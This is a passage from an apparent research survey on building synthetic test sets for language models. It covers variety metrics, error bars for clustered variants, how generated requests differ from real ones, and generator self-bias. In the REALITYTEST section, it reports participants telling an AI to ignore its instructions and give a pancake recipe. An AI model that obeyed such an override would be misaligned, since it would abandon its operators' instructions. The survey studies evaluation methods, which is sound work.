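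*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) used open models to generate labelled examples for standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and removed near-duplicates by comparing their wording. The models often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as was needed to match the size of a human-written dataset. These models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so current large models may produce fewer near-duplicates.

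### Getting more varied cases

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. The prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%. They reason that a model tends to give the most typical reply, which is a typical story when the prompt asks for one story and a range of stories when it asks for a distribution. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct prompting did. The model whose score on poems had fallen to 10.8% scored about 30% with this method.

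Much of the gain in variety may come just from asking for several answers in one call. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, direct prompting scored 1.83, a plain request for a list scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, scored 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the three scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no benefit from asking for probabilities on questions with many known answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the known ones with a plain request for all of them and 87.2% with verbalized sampling.

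Variety also matters when developers train on the cases. Zhang and colleagues used different prompts to generate sets of 1,000 maths problems, then trained small models on each set. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% after training on problems from direct prompting and rose to 37.5% after training on problems from the best version of verbalized sampling.

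Other methods choose a situation separately from writing it out. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes one that samples a short plan at a high temperature and then has the model write it out at the normal temperature. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each, and reports up to five times better coverage of known answers. Similarly, the shop could have the model list 40 reasons for returning a heater and use an ordinary program to pick one for each call. Experiments by Jang and colleagues support splitting the work this way. When they asked a model to describe a distribution instead of sampling from it, the average gap fell from 0.52 to 0.03.

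Generating more variants may require a longer list. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* warns that methods designed to vary a small set of answers eventually repeat themselves.

### Measures of spread

A change meant to make outputs more varied can appear to work on one measure but not on another. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of the embeddings rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance.

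A simple measure is the near-duplicate rate, the share of variants whose similarity to some other variant exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 would often be too low for embeddings, since many pairs with different ideas exceed it. Qu and colleagues point out that filtering by embedding distance accepts variants that differ only in irrelevant details and rejects variants whose one small difference is the point of the test. For the shop, a student's complaint and a retired teacher's long story can be worded very differently but pose the same problem. Adding "the plug sparked" to a message barely changes its embedding but reverses the correct response. Their diversity gate therefore compares structure instead, though it rejects only exact matches.

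The Vendi score summarises a whole set as an effective number of different items. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between all $n$ variants, with 1 for each variant's similarity to itself, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They sum to 1 and show how the set divides into distinct directions. The score is

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

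where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. Take four variants in two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so $V = \exp(\ln 2) = 2$. For four variants, $V$ ranges from 1, when they are identical, to 4, when they have nothing in common.

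Real similarities are rarely 0. If the two pairs had a similarity of 0.7 to each other, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, the eigenvalues would be 0.85 and 0.15 and the score about 1.5. Fifty variants with fifty different ideas would score only about 5.8 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7. Vendi scores are therefore useful for comparing sets of the same size with the same similarity measure, but they don't measure how many situations a set contains.

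Coverage measures this more directly, once the evaluator has a list of situation types from real use and has labelled every variant by type. If the shop's past requests fall into 20 types, such as a lost receipt or an unwanted gift, and the 120 variants include five of those types, coverage is 25%.

Jiang and colleagues built a list of request types that evaluators of general assistants could use. They labelled about 100 open-ended requests from WildChat by hand, grouped the labels into 17 types, and used GPT-4o to apply them to 26,070 requests. GPT-4o also generated 314 types outside the list, so a test set that covered all 17 would still have gaps. The researchers kept only English, non-toxic, single-message requests of 15 to 200 characters, so their list would be a poor guide to long tasks or harmful requests.

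### Bloom's diversity setting

Bloom's diversity setting is the share of variants that are new ideas. In a suite of 50, a setting of 0.2 gives ten base scenarios with five versions each, and a setting of 1 gives 50 separate scenarios. Gupta and colleagues generated six suites with different settings and had a model rate the variety of each suite without showing it the setting. The ratings rose with the setting, so the setting seems to work.

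Gupta and colleagues also compared the scores of the five versions of each scenario. The scores varied most when a scenario's average was in the middle of the 1-to-10 scale, and little when nearly all versions scored high or nearly all scored low. They conclude that small differences in the interaction can raise or lower the score of a mid-range scenario. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an average close to 1 or 10 leaves the individual scores little room to vary.

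Repeating a scenario five times without changing it gave the same pattern, so some of the variation between versions may be chance. To separate chance from the effect of the changes, an evaluator needs to run each version several times. Extra versions are most informative for scenarios with mid-range scores, because if the first four versions all score 10, the fifth probably will too.

### What clustering does to error bars

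Because versions of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, 50 variants in groups of five contain less information than 50 separate scenarios. Let $n$ be the number of variants, $m$ the number in each group, and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two variants in the same group. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, grouping makes no difference and the 50 variants count as 50. If $\rho$ is 1, all versions of a scenario give the same result and the 50 variants count as 10. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they count as $50/(1 + 4 \times 0.5)$, or about 17.

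For a measured failure rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. At a failure rate of 30%, treating the 50 variants as independent gives a standard error of about 6.5 points and a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 43%. An effective sample size of 17 gives a standard error of about 11 points and an interval of roughly 8% to 52%. Two models with failure rates of 20% and 40% might look clearly different if the variants are treated as independent, but not if the effective sample size is 17.

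Adding more versions of the same scenarios soon stops helping. With ten base scenarios and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective size cannot exceed $10/0.5 = 20$. A hundred versions of each would give 1,000 variants but an effective size of only 19.8. Fifty base scenarios with one version each would require far fewer runs and be much more informative, provided they really are different. In Qu and colleagues' larger benchmark, which has five variants per seed, a $\rho$ of 0.5 would raise the standard error on Claude Code's 12.4% rate from 1.5 points to 2.6.

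An evaluator can avoid estimating $\rho$ by averaging the results for each base scenario and calculating the standard error from those averages. When comparing two models, running both on the same variants and averaging the difference within each base scenario helps because it cancels out difficulty that affects both models equally.

The formula corrects only for the groups that the evaluator knows about. If a generating model puts the same kind of customer in all ten base scenarios, the error bar won't account for that similarity. Gupta and colleagues generate each suite three times and report how much the results vary between runs, but this can't reveal a pattern that the generating model repeats in all three.

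### Why a varied set can still be unrepresentative

The near-duplicate rate and the Vendi score compare variants only with each other, and coverage doesn't measure how common each type is, so a set can score well on all three and still have the wrong proportions of each type. A set can also be balanced on one attribute but not on another. When Gupta and colleagues had models write political questions, the topics were fairly evenly spread, but no combination of model and settings produced many questions of the cultural kind.

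Asking the model for probabilities doesn't solve this either. Zhang and colleagues had a model name US states with probabilities, and the resulting distribution closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Frequencies in training text may be very different from those in a shop's support requests. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes the general point that restoring diversity is no substitute for matching a particular distribution.

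More variety can make a set less like real use, because real requests concentrate on a few common kinds. In the earlier file-deletion example, the real mix of three kinds of request has an effective number of 1.4. The generated set with equal shares of each kind has an effective number of 3, the highest possible, but it greatly overstates the failure rate.

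## How generated requests differ from real ones in wording and content

Generated requests can be varied and still be ones that few people would send. They may cover different topics from real requests, or cover the same topics but be easier or harder to handle. Reweighting the generated requests can partly correct a difference in topics, but not a difference in difficulty.

Most direct comparisons come from tests of retrieval-augmented systems, which search a collection of documents for passages related to a question and give them to a language model to use in its answer. These systems are easy to test with generated questions, because an evaluator can give a model each document and ask for questions that the document answers.

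### Length and detail

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 real ones for a student chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated its questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. The real ones came from 89 students who answered a survey about what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the real ones 6.8. One generated question was about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote questions like "Timetable?" and "Session end date?". Kucia and Gawlik warn that the students' questions may be shorter than they would be in a conversation, because people put less effort into a survey.

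Search queries show a smaller difference in the same direction. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examines the 82 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2023, a shared test for search systems. People wrote 51 of the queries, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older Google model, wrote 13. Based on the published word counts, the human queries average about 5.8 words and the generated ones about 8.6. "The" makes up 5.6% of the words in the generated queries and 2.4% in the human ones, probably because people leave out small words when they type searches.

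Generated questions also tend to be more specific than human ones. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) found this in three of the four datasets it examined (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). In one dataset, a human question was how many state parks there are in Virginia, while a generated one was which award a named actor won at a named festival in 2009. The exception was SQuAD, a set of questions crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles, where the human questions were very specific too. This suggests the difference comes partly from writing a question with the document at hand. A real user doesn't know what the document contains or which terms it uses.

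Missing details can change what a good answer is. A customer who types "heater refund" to the online shop's assistant hasn't said when the heater arrived or whether it works, so the assistant should ask. A generated message that follows the seed closely will include both facts, so a test made of such messages never checks whether the assistant asks for missing details.

### What people ask about

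The students' questions also covered different topics. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of them but only 8.3% of the generated questions. Another 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, which none of the generated questions covered. Internships and thesis procedures made up 16.0% of the generated questions and 3.4% of the real ones. The generated questions drew on 165 different pages or documents, while the real questions that a single page could answer drew on 53. A quarter of those real questions needed the university's academic calendar.

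Generating more questions would not have added many new topics. On average, a random sample of 165 generated questions covered 93% of the topics in the full generated set. The other 1,686 mostly added questions about more pages.

The largest difference in content is whether the documents answer the question. Every generated question had an answer there, because the model had written it from one of the documents. Of the 322 real questions, 157 (49%) did not match any single page. They depended on the student's own circumstances, needed live data or were too vague. The right response to these may be to ask for more detail, say that the documents don't contain the answer, or refer the student to a member of staff. A chatbot that invents answers to such questions could still get a perfect score on the generated set, because the set doesn't include any.

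*REALITYTEST* (2026), a project by the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how much generated requests can miss even on a narrow subject. The researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies asked directly, as an evaluator might expect ("Are you a bot?"). Others asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?"), requested a video call, or tried to trick an AI into revealing itself by telling it to ignore its instructions and provide a pancake recipe. Another 37% didn't probe explicitly, partly because some participants had misunderstood the task.

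The researchers compared these replies with 100 machine-written questions. They measured difference in meaning by the distance between embeddings, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average distance between two questions was 0.85 for those written by people and 0.53 for the machine-written ones. It was still 0.78 among people who had asked directly, so the indirect questions explain only a small part of the difference.

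### Scores on real and generated questions

Kucia and Gawlik ran three versions of the chatbot's search on both sets. Two search by meaning, using embeddings, and the third, a hybrid, also looks for matching keywords. The score is the share of questions for which the right page was among the top five results. The last row of the table shows the score for a rule that returns the five most requested pages for every question.

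| Method | Generated questions | Real questions | Seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search by meaning (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Search by meaning (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
| Same five pages every time | 0.233 | 0.545 | – |

On real questions, the best search did no better than the fixed rule, although the rule depends on knowing in advance which pages are most popular. When only the first result counted, the searches found the right page 32% of the time, somewhat better than the 25% that always returning the academic calendar would have achieved. Even so, the searches were much less useful to students than the generated questions suggested.

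Scores were lower on real questions than on generated ones in six of the seven largest topics that both sets shared, and the difference remained significant after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic, so the different mix of topics doesn't explain the drop. The exception was class schedules, where a broad keyword was enough to find the main schedule page and the generated questions were needlessly complicated.

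Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking of the methods reverses, with the hybrid leading on generated questions and the Qdrant search by meaning leading on real ones. But only 165 real questions had a page to find, so Qdrant's score of 0.545 and the hybrid's 0.527 correspond to 90 and 87 correct results. A three-question difference could easily be chance. The more reliable finding is that the hybrid's lead of almost five points on generated questions disappears on real ones, probably because short questions contain few keywords to match. A developer who relied on the generated set would have chosen a slower search for no clear benefit.

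Van Elburg and colleagues tested more directly whether rankings stay the same when the test set changes. They used about 100 human and 100 generated questions for each of four datasets, two of them public and two from people using internal assistants at Pega, a software company. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

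Retrieval settings ranked in mostly the same order on generated questions as on real ones. The researchers compared four versions of a system that differed in how many passages they retrieved and whether they dropped weak matches. On three measures of how closely an answer matched a reference answer, the average Kendall's tau between the two rankings was between 0.67 and 0.84. Four versions form only six pairs, so ranking one pair differently lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The ranking was also fairly easy to reproduce, because versions that retrieved more text usually did better on both kinds of question.

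One measure of retrieval quality, which checks whether useful passages come first, had an average tau of only 0.08. The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, so retrieving only one passage looked adequate, even though it was often too little for questions in most of the human sets.

Language models did not reliably rank in the same order on generated questions as on real ones. When van Elburg and colleagues kept the retrieval settings fixed and compared up to five models, the rank correlation (tau) was near or below zero for several combinations of dataset and measure. They suggest that simpler, more specific questions leave less room for models to differ, and that the generated questions may favour GPT-4o, which wrote them and was one of the five models. They did not test any of these correlations for statistical significance because they compared so few systems.

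All four versions of the system also scored lower on human questions. The true difference may be larger for the Pega assistants, because an expert had removed questions that seemed irrelevant or not sensible from one of the two sets, and the researchers considered only answerable questions. Rahmani and colleagues also found that search systems generally scored higher on generated queries, but the systems ranked in a broadly similar order.

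### Political prompts that look real

The retrieval studies used simple instructions and did not show the generating model any real requests. Other researchers have trained generating models on real prompts. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, instead gave Claude Opus 4.8 detailed instructions and 20 example prompts from public chat logs, and asked it to write prompts about political issues. Three people then ranked the prompts within each of 120 sets by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each set contained one real prompt, one generated prompt and one made by filling a slot in a template.

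Three people ranked prompts by how real they looked. Real prompts received 39.2% of the first places, generated prompts 36.1% and templated prompts 24.7%. Generated prompts can therefore look about as real as genuine ones, at least to these three people, who often disagreed (their agreement was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1). The gap was wider for requests for an opinion, where real prompts received 41.7% of the first places and generated prompts 31.7%.

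A second experiment found a difference that did not show up in the ranking. Two people read prompts from all three sources and tried to identify the topic, the user's stance, and whether the user wanted information, an opinion or help with writing. Their chance-corrected agreement with the intended label for what the user wanted was 0.82 for generated prompts and 0.49 for real ones. Real users often ask questions like "Is mass immigration generally beneficial to the host country?", which could be a request for facts or for a view. The labels for real prompts came from a model and Chalkidis's corrections, so some of the disagreement may come from labelling errors. But the gap would also be expected if generated prompts express their assigned purpose more clearly than people express what they want.

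Some generated prompts were unclear because they referred to a war without naming it. Chalkidis had the generating model fix them before the next experiment.

That experiment tested whether the way prompts are made changes the political stance that an evaluator measures. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the templated and generated prompts, and three judge models rated which side each answer favoured. A group's average rating could range from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. For prompts meant to be neutral, the averages were 0.48 points from neutral with templated prompts and 0.07 with generated ones.

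The largest differences were on climate change and the war in Ukraine. For neutral requests for information about climate change, the average score was −1.63 for templated prompts and −0.39 for generated ones, where negative numbers mean the answers favoured urgent action. Chalkidis attributes this to the text inserted into the templates. A phrase such as "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" fits every template, but it seems to imply that a response is needed. The evaluator then attributes a leaning to the model that came partly from the question. When the prompts were meant to take a side, the two methods still differed by 0.41 points on average, but in no consistent direction.

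Chalkidis did not run the real prompts through the model because there were too few for most combinations of topic, task and stance. The experiment therefore shows that prompt construction affects the result, but not which method comes closer to the answers real users get. Real users may ask leading questions too. Of the 150 real prompts about immigration, 52 leaned towards restricting it, 12 leaned the other way and 86 were neutral, while the generated set had equal numbers of each. Chalkidis doesn't consider the logs representative either, but the comparison shows that realistic individual prompts can add up to an unrealistic mix.

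### Invented software packages

In the retrieval studies, generated questions were easier than real ones. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found the opposite for coding models. These models sometimes tell the user to install a package (ready-made software) that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it. Churilov gave five models 20,163 programming questions from Stack Overflow, a site where developers ask each other for help, and 19,806 questions written by a language model. The table shows the percentage of packages in the models' answers that didn't exist, with two subsets for each source.

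| Model | Stack Overflow questions | Generated questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 and 3.46 | 3.79 and 4.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.00 and 2.56 | 4.56 and 5.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.67 and 3.04 | 5.37 and 6.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.68 and 4.15 | 4.97 and 5.70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.52 and 1.82 | 5.37 and 6.28 |

Every model had a higher rate on both generated subsets than on either Stack Overflow subset. The models' ranking also changed. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rates on Stack Overflow questions, but it had the highest rate on one generated subset and tied for the highest on the other. It also returned no usable code for 31.5% of all prompts, so its rates may depend partly on which prompts those were.

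Churilov tentatively suggests that generated questions are further from the models' training data and so reveal failures that developers' own questions don't. This is plausible, but Churilov didn't measure either set's distance from that data, and at least two more specific explanations would also fit. The models may have seen the Stack Overflow questions during training, along with answers that name the right packages. The questions may also differ in content, since developers asking for help with an error often name the package already, while a generated question may only describe a task, so the model has to choose a package.

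Testing the models on Stack Overflow questions posted after their training data ends would help separate these explanations. If the rates rose to the level of the generated questions, the models' familiarity with the older questions would be the likely cause of the difference. If the rates stayed low, an evaluator could compare real and generated questions that call for the same packages to see whether content explains the difference. Churilov reused an earlier study's prompts and added none, which made the results comparable with that study but ruled out this test.

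Churilov also concludes that rates on curated questions are lower bounds on the rates in deployment. This follows only if real requests to coding assistants are at least as difficult as Stack Overflow questions. Neither set of questions is a sample of such requests, since one was generated and people wrote the Stack Overflow questions for other developers. The generated questions are useful for finding invented names, but the rate in everyday use could be closer to either figure, or outside the range between them.

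### Rewriting prompts in the style of different people

One way to make wording more varied is to have a model rewrite existing test questions as different people might have written them. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, did this for three benchmarks, covering questions about a conversation, common sense and data-science code. They used 1,200 personas, made by adding details such as age, native language or education level to 100 short character descriptions. The rewriting model had to keep all the information and add none, and a checking step removed rewrites if the correct answer no longer followed from them.

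The rewritten questions were more varied than the originals, with the share of distinct short word sequences rising from 0.75 to 0.84. Scores also changed, even though the content was supposed to stay the same. Truong and colleagues report average score gaps between the best and worst quarters of personas of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points on the three benchmarks. These figures may be relative changes instead, because their example model fell from 0.18 to 0.12 on the coding benchmark, a drop of six points, or one third.

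Fourteen personas were in the worst quarter on all three benchmarks for at least six of the ten models tested, and nine of them had less than a high school education. Questions from the personas with the worst results had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty, while those from the personas with the best results had more academic and technical language. The ten models differed widely in ability, and their order hardly changed. But in a simulation with the more closely matched models on the coding benchmark's public leaderboard, changing the mix of personas could move a model down 19 places or up 14.

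These results are good evidence that wording can affect scores, but they don't show how well the models serve people without a high school education. Truong and colleagues did not compare the rewrites with real people's writing, and they say the personas aren't meant to represent how any group writes. The rewriting model also had to use correct American English and keep every detail. This rules out spelling mistakes, fragments and missing information, which were some of the most obvious differences in the students' questions.

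### Which differences change scores

A search query's length may have little effect by itself. Rahmani and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of several query properties on a score from 0 to 1. When people judged the results, each extra word lowered the score by only 0.004, so three extra words would lower it by about 0.01. Queries from GPT-4 scored 0.059 higher than other queries after allowing for length and a measure of difficulty, so something else about them seems to have made them easier. This estimate is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because it rests on 18 GPT-4 queries and the regression doesn't account for the fact that many systems answered the same queries.

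Phrasing can matter a great deal even when the request is the same. *REALITYTEST* put the direct questions, such as "Are you human or an AI chatbot?", to 17 text models and recorded whether each model said it was an AI. The choice of question accounted for 26% of the variation in the results and the choice of model for 18%. The study didn't test the models on the machine-written questions, so it isn't clear whether those would have made the models look more or less honest.

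The evidence is strongest that scores change when generated requests differ from real ones in what they ask for, how much they leave out and what they take for granted. Missing information matters most when the right response is to ask a question or admit ignorance, which a test made only of complete, answerable requests can't measure. Differences in phrasing also change scores, but it is hard to predict whether they raise or lower them. None of these studies tested spelling mistakes separately, so those may be noticeable without affecting scores. Requests that look real can still differ from real ones, as the generated political prompts did when they passed for real but expressed their purpose more clearly.

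Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries before deployment. An evaluator could also use these queries to test whether wording or content affects a particular system's score. A model would rewrite each query in the style of the generated set without adding facts, then write a second version that fills in the missing details. If the score changes after the first rewrite, wording affects it. If it changes only after the second, the generated requests are easier or harder because of the information they contain, and adding typos to them won't correct that.

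## How the choice of generating model changes the scores

Van Elburg and colleagues suspected that their generated questions favoured GPT-4o, which had written them and was also one of the models under test. A model's advantage on tests it wrote is called self-bias. The generating model also determines what the questions cover and how much they pressure the target model, so replacing it can change every target model's scores.

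### Measuring self-bias

A model's raw score on its own test doesn't reveal self-bias, because some models write harder tests than others. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide the score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They then subtract the same ratio for a test that people wrote:

$$b(M) = \frac{s(M, T_M)}{\bar{s}(T_M)} - \frac{s(M, T_H)}{\bar{s}(T_H)}$$

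Here $s(M, T)$ is model $M$'s score on test $T$, and $\bar{s}(T)$ is the reference models' average score on that test. $T_M$ is the test $M$ wrote, and $T_H$ is the test humans wrote.

In this hypothetical example, three models each write a test, and each model takes all three tests plus one written by humans. The same three models serve as the reference group. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

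| | A's test | B's test | C's test | Human-written test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 96 | 52 | 77 | 66 |
| Model B | 76 | 55 | 70 | 60 |
| Model C | 68 | 43 | 63 | 54 |
| Average | 80 | 50 | 70 | 60 |

Model A's self-bias is 96/80 − 66/60, or 0.10. Model B's is 55/50 − 60/60, also 0.10, although B scores five points lower on its own test than on the human-written one. B's test is hard for all three models, but B scores highest on it. Model C scores nine points higher on its own test than on the human-written one because its test is easier, and its self-bias is 63/70 − 54/60, or zero.

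Yuan and colleagues ran this comparison with seven models. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with an average score of 60%, these biases would add about 6 and 3.5 points.

Some models did relatively worse on all the generated tests than on the human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to those models having seen the human-written questions in training. Such exposure distorts the self-bias of individual models but not the average, because when the same models serve as the reference group, their ratios on the human-written test always average 1, however many of them have seen it.

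### Wrong answers in the answer key

Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes of self-bias. To test style, they had each model reword human-written questions. To test subject matter, they kept each model's own questions but had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reword and answer them in place of human annotators. To test the answer key, they kept the human-written questions and had each model write the answers.

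| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The answer key had by far the largest effect on scores. A model that makes a mistake in the key tends to repeat it when it takes the test, and so gets credit for a wrong answer. In the refund example, a generating model might count the shop's 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. It would then get credit for making the same mistake on the test, while models that read the policy properly would lose marks.

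One solution is to take the answers from a source other than the generating model. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) takes them from structured data about each patient, which a language model only writes up as medical records. When a second model wrote up some of the patients again, the ranking of the four tested models stayed essentially the same. Many behavioural tests have no answer key, which removes this cause of self-bias, but a judge model that shares the generating model's mistakes could reintroduce the bias.

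### How Silencer reduces self-bias

Yuan and colleagues' method, Silencer, has several models write tests for the same task. The models first share their lists of topics, then reword one another's questions. Each model receives the others' answers to its questions and can correct its answer key. Finally, a program combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose scores agree with the scores on the combined test. It recalculates the weights until they stabilize.

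With Silencer, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 across three tasks and two ways of generating questions. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.66 to 0.83. Silencer used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement came from combining the tests. In mathematics, exchanging topics, wording and answers reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests with equal weights then reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights reduced it to 0.014. Part of this reduction is dilution, because each of seven contributing models wrote only a seventh of the questions. With equal weights, the remaining self-bias was 0.031 with three generating models and 0.008 with seven.

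The weights also depend on agreement between the generating models. If most of them miss the same kind of case, Silencer could give less weight to the one test that covers it. Yuan and colleagues tested Silencer only on tasks with a correct answer, so it is less clear how well it would work for behaviours such as sycophancy.

### When one model writes and scores the test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation, where deciding which answer is better takes more judgment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and each model scored the translations of the texts it had written. The table shows each model's average rank, where 1 is best.

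| Model ranked | Gemini writes and scores | GPT-4.1 writes and scores | Claude writes and scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked first on the test it generated. Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative value means that the model does better on its own test. For Claude, this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2, or −0.55. The figures for GPT-4.1 and Gemini are −0.29 and −0.26. This measure assumes that the other two models' tests rank a model correctly, so a model would also look biased if those tests underrated it.

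Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing the test by replacing the judge model with a separate program that estimates translation quality. Self-bias fell to −0.09 for Claude, −0.12 for Gemini and −0.24 for GPT-4.1. They then isolated the effect of scoring by having the models score translations of human-written texts. Self-bias in that test was −0.30 for both Claude and Gemini and −0.44 for GPT-4.1.

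Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the tests and the bias from scoring compound. All three models showed more bias when they did both than when they only wrote the tests. But GPT-4.1 favoured itself more when it only scored than when it did both, so the effects don't simply add up.

The researchers think the writing bias arises because models repeat a few patterns in languages they are weak in, and each model performs best on its own patterns. For example, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, compared with none of Claude's. When the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba, self-bias was much smaller, at most 0.15 in either direction.

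Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended chat requests. They describe self-bias as near zero in English and Korean and much stronger in Bemba and Aymara. That description fits Gemini, whose self-bias was −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba, but not GPT-4.1, whose self-bias was about the same in English (−0.21), Korean (−0.21) and Bemba (−0.22). An evaluator who works only in English therefore can't assume self-bias is negligible.

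Using more varied texts helped somewhat. Xu and colleagues selected the 50 texts from each model that were least like its other texts, and compared them with a random 50. When the separate program scored the translations, self-bias was −0.17 with the varied texts and −0.21 with the random ones for Gemini, −0.20 and −0.24 for GPT-4.1, and 0.05 and −0.05 for Claude. But selecting varied texts can't correct a judge model that favours its own translations.

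Self-bias also matters less when the models are far apart in quality. The same three models agreed on the ranking of three weaker open models, although GPT-4.1 showed some bias towards one of them.

### Changing the models in Bloom

Self-bias only affects comparisons that include the generating model or closely related models. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the generating model can also alter a test in ways that could affect any target model. They had four models each write 100 single-message scenarios for a test of political bias, then had another model classify them. Claude Opus 4.1 and xAI's Grok 4 mostly wrote requests for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, mostly wrote questions about policy. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a strong Democratic slant than the others, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Nearly all of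 GPT-5's questions were neutral.

A chatbot that stays neutral unless the user takes a side would probably look less biased on GPT-5's questions than on Grok 4's. Gupta and colleagues classified the questions but didn't compare target models' scores on them, so the size of this effect is unknown. Other settings also changed the mix of questions. Adding an example from each side of politics produced more slanted questions in both directions. Letting the generating model consult the two main US parties' websites produced mostly neutral questions about policy.

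Gupta and colleagues also varied the model that runs the conversations. Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each of three planted quirks, four models ran them, and Opus 4.1 scored all the transcripts. One quirk makes the target model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the model with this quirk scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model on the 10-point scale. When the other models ran them, the difference was about 6 points.

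For example, if the ordinary model averaged 2 points, the quirky one would average about 3 with GPT-5 and 8 with the others. With Bloom's threshold of 7, one evaluator might report an elicitation rate near zero and another a very high one for the same target model and scenarios.

Opus 4.1 separated the quirky and ordinary models best on all three quirks. It may have had an advantage because it also wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and because the targets were other Claude models. Gupta and colleagues have the impression that GPT-5 simulates complex technical settings better, so the ranking might be different in a test of coding agents.

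### Cases where the choice mattered less

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models on emotional support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four subjects, including loneliness, and GPT-5.4 wrote them for three others, including grief. Huang and colleagues report that each model family showed the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses whichever model wrote the scenarios.

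However, neither model wrote scenarios for the other's subjects, so the effects of writer and subject can't be separated. The consistent patterns are still reassuring, because a strong effect of the writer would probably have disrupted them unless differences between the subjects cancelled it out. But the choice of writer could have raised or lowered all of a family's scores without changing their pattern.

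Huang and colleagues also changed the model that played the user. GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice when someone mainly wanted to be heard, with simulated users from each of three model families. The drop ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points on a 10-point scale, so the direction of the result seems reliable, but its size depends on the simulated user.

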